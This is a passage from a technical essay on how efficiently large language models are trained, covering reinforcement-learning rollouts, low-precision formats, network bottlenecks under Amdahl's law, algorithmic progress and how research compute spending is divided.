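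Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WAR*, describe a scheduler that preferentially assigns each rollout to a chip that still holds its state and gives priority to rollouts whose simulated computer is about to time out. On 16 H100s with many rollouts in progress, Qwen3-32B generated text up to 1.6 times as fast as with a standard scheduler, without using outdated weights.

### Getting more from each read of memory

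The simplest way to use memory better is to generate more responses per step. When Li and colleagues increased the batch from 256 to 1,024 responses on the same chips, generation time rose from 39 to 68 seconds, so throughput was 2.3 times higher. In another test, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model reached a set accuracy in 8.4 hours with 8,192 responses per update, compared with 11.9 hours with 1,024.

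Doubling the batch size again raised the training time to 14.7 hours, because the model needed 60% more rollouts to reach the same accuracy. The critical batch size therefore limits this remedy too. As in image training, the learning rate has to rise with the batch size. When Li and colleagues doubled the original batch size but left the learning rate unchanged, training took 42% longer.

Another remedy, speculative decoding, helps when few responses are in progress. A fast method guesses the next few tokens, and the model checks them all in one pass, so one read of the weights can yield several tokens. Its exact form leaves the probabilities of the generated text unchanged, which makes it one of the safer remedies. The guesses may come from a small model, a compressed copy of the model itself or, as in Xu and colleagues' system, earlier rollouts. Their system ran 1.4 times as fast with few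 rollouts in progress. With many in progress, checking wrong guesses can take more time than the correct ones save, so the system turns speculative decoding off.

Chips can also generate text using fewer bits per number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that 8-bit weights double generation speed, which is plausible when weights make up nearly all of the data read. With 30 long responses on the 8-billion-parameter model, however, weights are only 16 of the 79 GB read, so halving them reduces the total by about 10%. Getting close to double the speed would require shrinking the stored state as well.

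The risk is that the model generating the text no longer quite matches the model being trained on it. The two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and these differences multiply over a long response. If each token's probability were off by 0.1% in the same direction, the probability of a 10,000-token response would be off by a factor of about 22,000. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel. Some mismatch exists even at full precision, because the programs for generating and training do the arithmetic in a different order. Developers correct for the mismatch by weighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, which keeps the update roughly right but makes it noisier when the ratios vary a lot.

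### Training on text from older weights

Asynchronous systems generate text on some chips while training on others. By the time a rollout reaches training, the model's weights have changed. The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability under the old ones. A token whose probability has risen from 20% to 30% therefore counts 1.5 times as much.

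Running two phases at the same time instead of in turn can at most double the speed. The survey lists speedups of 2.8 times for AReaL and 10.7 times for LlamaRL, which trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 1,024 H100s. Those figures must include other improvements, such as no longer waiting for the longest rollout. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a smaller speedup of 1.3 to 1.5 times for separating the two phases.

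Most systems keep the weights no more than a few steps out of date. Tian and colleagues found that using older weights gave diminishing gains in speed and could make the model worse, although the survey cites one method that stayed stable with weights 128 steps old. Nobody has compared methods at the same delay, so the safe limit is unclear.

Asynchronous training also does not eliminate waiting. In the TailRoll tests, the chips generating text were idle 17% of the time with current weights and 27% with weights up to two steps old, because the extra rollouts piled up on chips that were already busy. When Tian and colleagues tried different ways of dividing eight chips between the two tasks, idle time was as high as 60% of an iteration.

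The ReFlow system reuses recent rollouts alongside new ones, so it has to generate fewer, and it moves chips between generation and training as demand changes. On up to 128 chips, it processed training data up to 2.06 times as fast as other systems and produced models that were about as good or better. Reusing a fixed share of old rollouts without further safeguards slowed learning and gave a worse model.

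### Cutting off or deferring long rollouts

Developers can also set a length limit and raise it during training. DeepScaleR, a project from 2025, started at 8,000 tokens and ended at 24,000. It used about 3,800 hours of A100 time, compared with an estimated 70,000 for training at full length throughout. However, the model may learn to give short answers to questions that need long ones.

TailRoll stops a response that is delaying a training step once enough other answers to the same question are complete, and leaves the unfinished text out of the update. Combined with moving responses between chips during generation, this shortened steps by 21–22% in training on long reasoning, and rewards stayed about the same or improved over 300 steps. This is decent evidence that the method works in short runs. But the longest responses are often for the hardest questions, so stopping them might harm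 the model over a longer run in ways that average reward doesn't show.

A system can instead pause long rollouts and finish them in a later step, which keeps the text already generated but mixes text from several versions of the weights. Zhang and colleagues start more rollouts than they need, train on the shortest first and return the rest to the queue. This cut the idle share from 74% to under 6%. On its own, training on the shortest first would fill the training data with short responses, so their system finishes one group of questions before loading the next.

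The choice of which rollouts to stop early affects the results of training. In a test of ESPO, a method the survey describes, using a learned rule to abandon unpromising rollouts led to a score of 46.3% on a mathematics contest, compared with 42.4% when the same share was stopped at random. The rule still cut off 2.7% of responses that would have succeeded. Stopping early is riskier for agents because their success may depend on the last action.

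The next table compares results from 2026. The gains measure different things, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Gain | What became faster |
|---|---|---|
| ReFlow: reusing recent rollouts | up to 2.06 times | training data processed per second |
| WAR: choosing chips by stored state, guessing tokens | 1.4–1.6 times | text generation |
| Li and colleagues: eight times the batch | 1.4 times | time to a set accuracy |
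| TailRoll: moving and stopping long responses | about 1.3 times | the whole step |

The gains from scheduling, early stopping and token guessing also don't multiply, because all three reduce the same wait for long responses and each leaves less for the others to save. Only 12 of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared have reported figures for both how much faster the system ran and how much less text it had to generate to learn.

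### Sending the new weights

In the last phase, which has no equivalent in pretraining, the generating chips receive the updated model. Sending a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 GB, takes 2.8 seconds over one 50 GB/s link or 0.35 seconds over a server's eight links. Rollout phases in the TailRoll tests took much longer, between 30 seconds and 11 minutes. The generating chips send back far less data than they receive, about 10 MB of tokens and probabilities per batch of rollouts.

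The chips that generate text can therefore be far from the training chips if the weights are sent efficiently. The AReaL-DTE system sends only the weights that have changed, which in its tests were under 2% per step. So few change probably because of the number format. With a typical learning rate of one millionth, a weight near 0.02 moves by about a millionth per step. In the usual 16-bit format, neighbouring values at that size are 0.00012 apart, so only about one weight in 120 reaches a new value. According to the survey, sending only the changed weights made transfers about 7 times as fast within a cluster and 20 times as fast between clusters, on up to 16 H200 chips.

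### Reinforcement learning's share of training

How much this matters depends on how much of a developer's training is reinforcement learning, and the leading companies disclose little about that. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, wrote that companies generally spent little on it compared with pretraining. The next month, xAI reported that Grok 4 had used ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning as Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. That is rapid growth, but it doesn't reveal what share of Grok 4's total computation went to reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis later wrote that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, which means that much of the new computation for those models must have gone into later training.

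The highest published share comes from the coding company Cursor. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that about 85% of the total computation behind Cursor's Composer 2.5 went into the company's own further training and reinforcement learning, nearly six times as much as all earlier training. The figure does not separate reinforcement learning from other further training. Cursor also started from a finished model by the Chinese company Moonshot, so the figure is of little use for estimating the share at a developer that pretrains its own models.

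Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Neither that post nor Radar Digital's report, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), shows how that compute was divided.

Reinforcement learning's share of FLOP also understates its share of chip time. Epoch AI assumes an MFU of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. At the midpoints, the same arithmetic takes twice as long in reinforcement learning, so a model that uses a third of its training FLOP on reinforcement learning would spend half of its chip time there. If rollouts take 70% of each step, generating text would take 35% of all training time. If reinforcement learning took only a tenth of the chip time, generation would take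 7%.

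## Where efficiency gains can come from

Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up any one part of training, such as text generation, communication or arithmetic. The formula is the same as for adding chips, where p is the part's share of the time and K is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a step takes 100 seconds, with 80 seconds of arithmetic and 20 seconds of exposed communication.

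| Change | Arithmetic | Exposed communication | Speed-up | Communication's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 s | 20 s | 1 | 20% |
| No exposed communication | 80 s | 0 s | 1.25 | 0% |
| Network 4 times as fast | 80 s | 5 s | 1.18 | 6% |
| Chips twice as fast | 40 s | 20 s | 1.67 | 33% |
| Chips 4 times as fast | 20 s | 20 s | 2.5 | 50% |
| Both 4 times as fast | 20 s | 5 s | 4 | 20% |

Engineers can remove the 20 seconds only once, which would make training 1.25 times as fast. Faster chips can bring a larger gain, but if the network stays the same, each generation speeds up training by less than the chips' rated improvement. The faster network increases training speed by 18% with the original chips and by 60% with chips four times as fast.

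The table overstates the gain from faster chips because it leaves out communication that overlaps with arithmetic. Suppose another 40 seconds of communication run during the backward pass, which takes about 53 of the 80 seconds of arithmetic. With chips four times as fast, the backward pass takes 13 seconds and can overlap with only 13 seconds of that communication. The other 27 seconds become exposed, so the step takes 67 seconds and the speed-up is 1.5 instead of 2.5. A profile that reports only exposed communication would omit the original 40 seconds, so it couldn't be used to predict this.

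MFU limits how much engineers can speed up a run with the same chips and number format. A run at 40% MFU could become at most 2.5 times as fast. Removing the 20 seconds of communication would raise MFU to 50%, leaving a possible further speedup of 2 times. Most of that would have to come from reducing memory traffic, small operations and idle time in pipelines. No large run gets close to the limit. Raising MFU from 40% to the 54% that Korthikanti and colleagues reached on A100s would make a run 1.35 times as fast.

 

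### Finding the upgrade that helps most

Engineers use sensitivity analysis to find which part of a system limits its speed. In a model of the system, they improve one part by 10%, leave the rest unchanged, and calculate how much shorter the job becomes. Chips that are 10% faster shorten the job by 9.1% if arithmetic takes all the time (1/1.1 is 0.909), and not at all if arithmetic is never the limit.

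Janapa Reddi works through an example of training a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 H100s. The system holds 64 copies of the model, each split across eight chips, and a step covers 4 million tokens. At 40% of peak speed, the arithmetic takes 8.3 seconds. The gradient exchange takes 0.69 seconds, but all except 0.10 seconds of it overlaps with the arithmetic. The reported sensitivity to peak arithmetic speed is −0.91, which appears to be the 9.1% reduction in time divided by the 10% increase in speed. Arithmetic is therefore almost the only limit, and a 10% faster network would save about a thousandth of the time.

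The answer changes on a larger cluster. The next table keeps the batch at 4 million tokens and adds copies of the model. It assumes that at least 15% of the exchange is exposed, as in the original example, and that the rest can overlap only with the backward pass.

| H100s | Arithmetic | Exposed communication | Time saved by 10% faster chips | Time saved by 10% faster network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
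| 512 | 8.3 s | 0.10 s | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| 4,096 | 1.04 s | 0.10 s | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| 8,192 | 0.52 s | 0.35 s | 1.8% | 7.3% |

Between 4,096 and 8,192 chips, the backward pass becomes shorter than the exchange that overlaps with it. Beyond that point, faster chips save time only in the forward pass, so upgrading the network helps more. Because doubling the number of chips changes which upgrade is better here, each sensitivity is valid only near the configuration it was calculated for.

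Even at 512 chips, the result partly follows from the assumptions. The model keeps the chips' efficiency fixed at 40%, so raising peak speed shortens any time they lose to memory or waiting by the same factor as the arithmetic. In Fernandez and colleagues' measurements, a 3.2-fold rise in peak speed made training only 2.2 times as fast. The example also has no separate entry for the exchanges that tensor parallelism requires. By the formula for arithmetic per byte, they would take about 1.4 seconds per step, twice as long as the gradient exchange, and they are harder to overlap with computation.

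In this run, pausing for 30 to 60 seconds every hour to save checkpoints takes 0.8–1.7% of the time, and exposed communication takes 1.2%. These figures don't support Janapa Reddi's statement that checkpoints take ten times as much time as communication.

### Faster chips and smaller numbers

Whether a gain can be repeated matters more than its size. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a one-time gain of 1.25 times equals seven weeks of growth, and even the full 2.5 times equals only seven months.

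Epoch AI estimates that chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, but it was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The cost of training has grown faster, by 3.5-fold a year, so most of the growth in computation has come from spending more.

Part of each new chip's advantage comes from using fewer bits per number. A 4-bit number in NVIDIA's NVFP4 format can have a magnitude of only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, so software gives each block of 16 numbers its own scale. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, multiplying by 200 turns it into 6. In the same block, 0.0075 becomes 1.5 and is stored exactly, but 0.001 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. One unusually large number can therefore make others in its block round to zero, which is why the blocks are small.

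Some parts of training are too sensitive for lower precision. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* recommends 32-bit numbers for the router, because small errors there could send tokens to different experts. Embeddings, the output layer, the main gradients and the optimizer state also keep their higher precision, and attention usually stays at 16 bits.

Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster matrix multiplication. If matrix multiplication takes 70% of the time in 16-bit training of Llama 3 405B and 50% in DeepSeek-V3, in line with NVIDIA's measurements, doubling its speed would make training 1.54 times as fast for Llama 3 405B and at most 1.33 times as fast for DeepSeek-V3. Quadrupling its speed with 4-bit numbers would raise these figures to 2.1 and 1.6. Converting numbers between formats also takes time, especially in models with many small experts, where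 the CPU already has difficulty issuing operations fast enough.

Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 256 Intel Gaudi 2 chips and reported about 34% higher throughput with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *FP8-LM*, reported a 75% gain over 16-bit training for a model of GPT-3's size on H100s. Their system also used 8-bit gradients and stored part of the optimizer state in 8 bits, which reduced memory use and data traffic. It was 37% faster than NVIDIA's own 8-bit software, which implies that NVIDIA's software was about 28% faster than 16-bit training.

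Storing numbers in fewer bits doesn't always reduce communication. MXFP8, NVIDIA's default 8-bit format for Blackwell, uses one scale for every 32 neighbouring numbers. The backward pass uses the transpose of each weight matrix, which changes which numbers are neighbours, so the chip needs a second 8-bit version. Sending both versions would take 16 bits per weight, so the software sends 16-bit weights instead. NVFP4 also needs two versions, but at 4 bits each they total 8 bits per weight. The 8-bit format recommended for the H100 scales weights in square blocks, which contain the same numbers after the matrix is transposed, so one version is enough.

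| Format | Multiplication speed | Bits sent per weight | Time to send weights ÷ time to multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 8-bit, square blocks (H100) | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| MXFP8 (Blackwell) | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| NVFP4 (Blackwell) | 4 | 8 | 2 |

All values are relative to 16-bit training on the same chip at peak speed. On Rubin, whose low-precision arithmetic is relatively faster, the last two rows would be about 4.4 if the software handled the formats the same way. Using fewer bits therefore makes the network more important for any method that gathers weights. The gain is also limited, because there is little room to go below 4 bits.

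### Networks and overlap

Overlapping communication with computation has already produced much of the speedup it can. NVIDIA reports that faster exchange software and overlap cut all-to-all communication in DeepSeek-V3 from up to 60% of training time to under 10%. If everything else took the same time, a fall from 60% to 10% would make training 2.25 times as fast. Removing the remaining 10% would make it only another 11% faster.

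Faster networks are different because they are needed again with every generation of chips. If the network speeds up as much as the chips do, communication's share of training time stays the same and training gets the full benefit of the faster chips. In the opening example, training becomes 4 times faster with such a network and 2.5 times faster without it. A one-off gain of 1.25 times therefore understates the network's contribution.

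### Algorithms that need less arithmetic

Better algorithms can reduce the work in training, but the speedup depends on which work they reduce. A model that needs half the arithmetic per token has the same effect as a chip twice as fast. In the opening example, it would speed up training by 1.67 times and raise communication's share of the time to 33%. Mixture-of-experts models are an extreme case of reducing arithmetic per token. A method that reaches the same result in half as many steps of the same size halves both arithmetic and communication, so it doubles the speed regardless of how training time is split between them.

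*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the combined effect of such improvements from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. Its fitted formula separates the effect of larger models and more data from the effect of publication year. The computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), so efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year (range 1.8 to 5.3).

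In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dispute what this number means. The earlier estimate implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times over the period. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a factor of 10, and other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. They found most of the missing gain only when they compared models at different scales, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, grows with the amount of computation. Including this effect, they could account for a factor of 6,930.

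The two studies roughly agree on how much efficiency the largest models have gained, but not on whether progress happens at a steady annual rate. A developer of small models would have gained a factor of less than 100 over 11 years, or at most 1.5 times a year. If most of the remaining gain depends on scale, slower growth in computation would also slow algorithmic progress, and a forecast that treats the two rates as independent and multiplies them would be too high. I find the second study more convincing for this period because it uses direct experiments, but its result depends heavily on one change of architecture and on extrapolation to large scale.

 

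Epoch AI's index of model capabilities also gives indirect evidence of recent progress. It has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training computation did not start growing faster to match, so new methods probably account for much of the difference. But reasoning models also use more computation to answer each question, so the faster rise is a poor measure of training efficiency.

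| Source of gain | Size | Can it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| No exposed communication, from 20% | 1.25 times | No |
| MFU from 40% to 54% | 1.35 times | No |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | about 1.3–1.75 times, measured | Perhaps once more, with 4 bits |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times a year | Yes, in bursts |
| Better algorithms | 1.5–2.8 times a year | Yes, but partly dependent on scale |

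### Shares of the money

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates what it cost to develop four large models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, with the price of the hardware spread over its useful life.

| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Research and development staff | 29–49% |
| AI chips | 23–32% |
| Other server parts | 15–22% |
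| Network between servers | 9–13% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

The network made up about a fifth of the hardware cost, so if doubling its speed doubles its price, the hardware costs 20% more. Training must then be at least 1.2 times as fast to break even. If the upgrade halves exposed communication, this requires exposed communication to take at least a third of training time before the upgrade. If it takes 20%, training becomes only 1.11 times as fast. A buyer who expects to install faster chips on the same network might still choose the upgrade.

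Energy is a small part of the cost in Janapa Reddi's example too. A 30-day run on 512 H100s costs $422,000 for the chips, with their price spread over a three-year life, and $15,500 for electricity. Cutting power use by 10% would save less than 0.5% of that total, while finishing the run 10% sooner would save 10%.

NVIDIA's sales suggest that networks are taking a larger share of hardware spending. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, computing brought in $43.0 billion of the company's $51.2 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Networking brought in the other 16%, up from about 10% a year earlier, because its revenue had grown by 162% and computing revenue by 56%. These figures leave out other companies' switches and cables, and they reflect NVIDIA's profit margins as well as its customers' needs.

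Staff are probably a smaller share of the total cost now than in Cottier and colleagues' estimates. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* finds that computing cost more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Those figures cover whole companies, including the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion reportedly went to training models.

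### Most research computation is not the final run

Most measurements of training efficiency come from single large runs, but those runs account for a small part of what developers spend on research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of released models' final runs with their developers' total spending on R&D compute.

| Developer | Spending on R&D computation | Share for final runs |
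|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The spending totals for the two Chinese companies come from stock-market filings. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's FLOP, an assumed MFU and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, so the final runs' shares of total spending are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%.

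These are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between runs. If final runs took 10% of spending and had twice the MFU of other research, they would account for 18% of FLOP.

The efficiency of one run seems much less important when Amdahl's law is applied to a whole research budget. If final runs take 10% of spending, making them 1.25 times as fast saves 2% of the budget, and making them free would save only 10%. Better chips, number formats and algorithms also help experiments. Faster networks help them less, because many experiments use too few chips to lose much time to communication.

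Forecasts of how large a single run can become need the same correction. A developer that spends 10% of its research computation on final runs could double their size by raising the share to 20%, without any gain in efficiency. Budgets are also growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, although part of that will serve users. A falling MFU in the largest runs would therefore raise their cost long before it stopped them from growing. But moving money from experiments to final runs would slow the search for better algorithms, which developers find through experiments.
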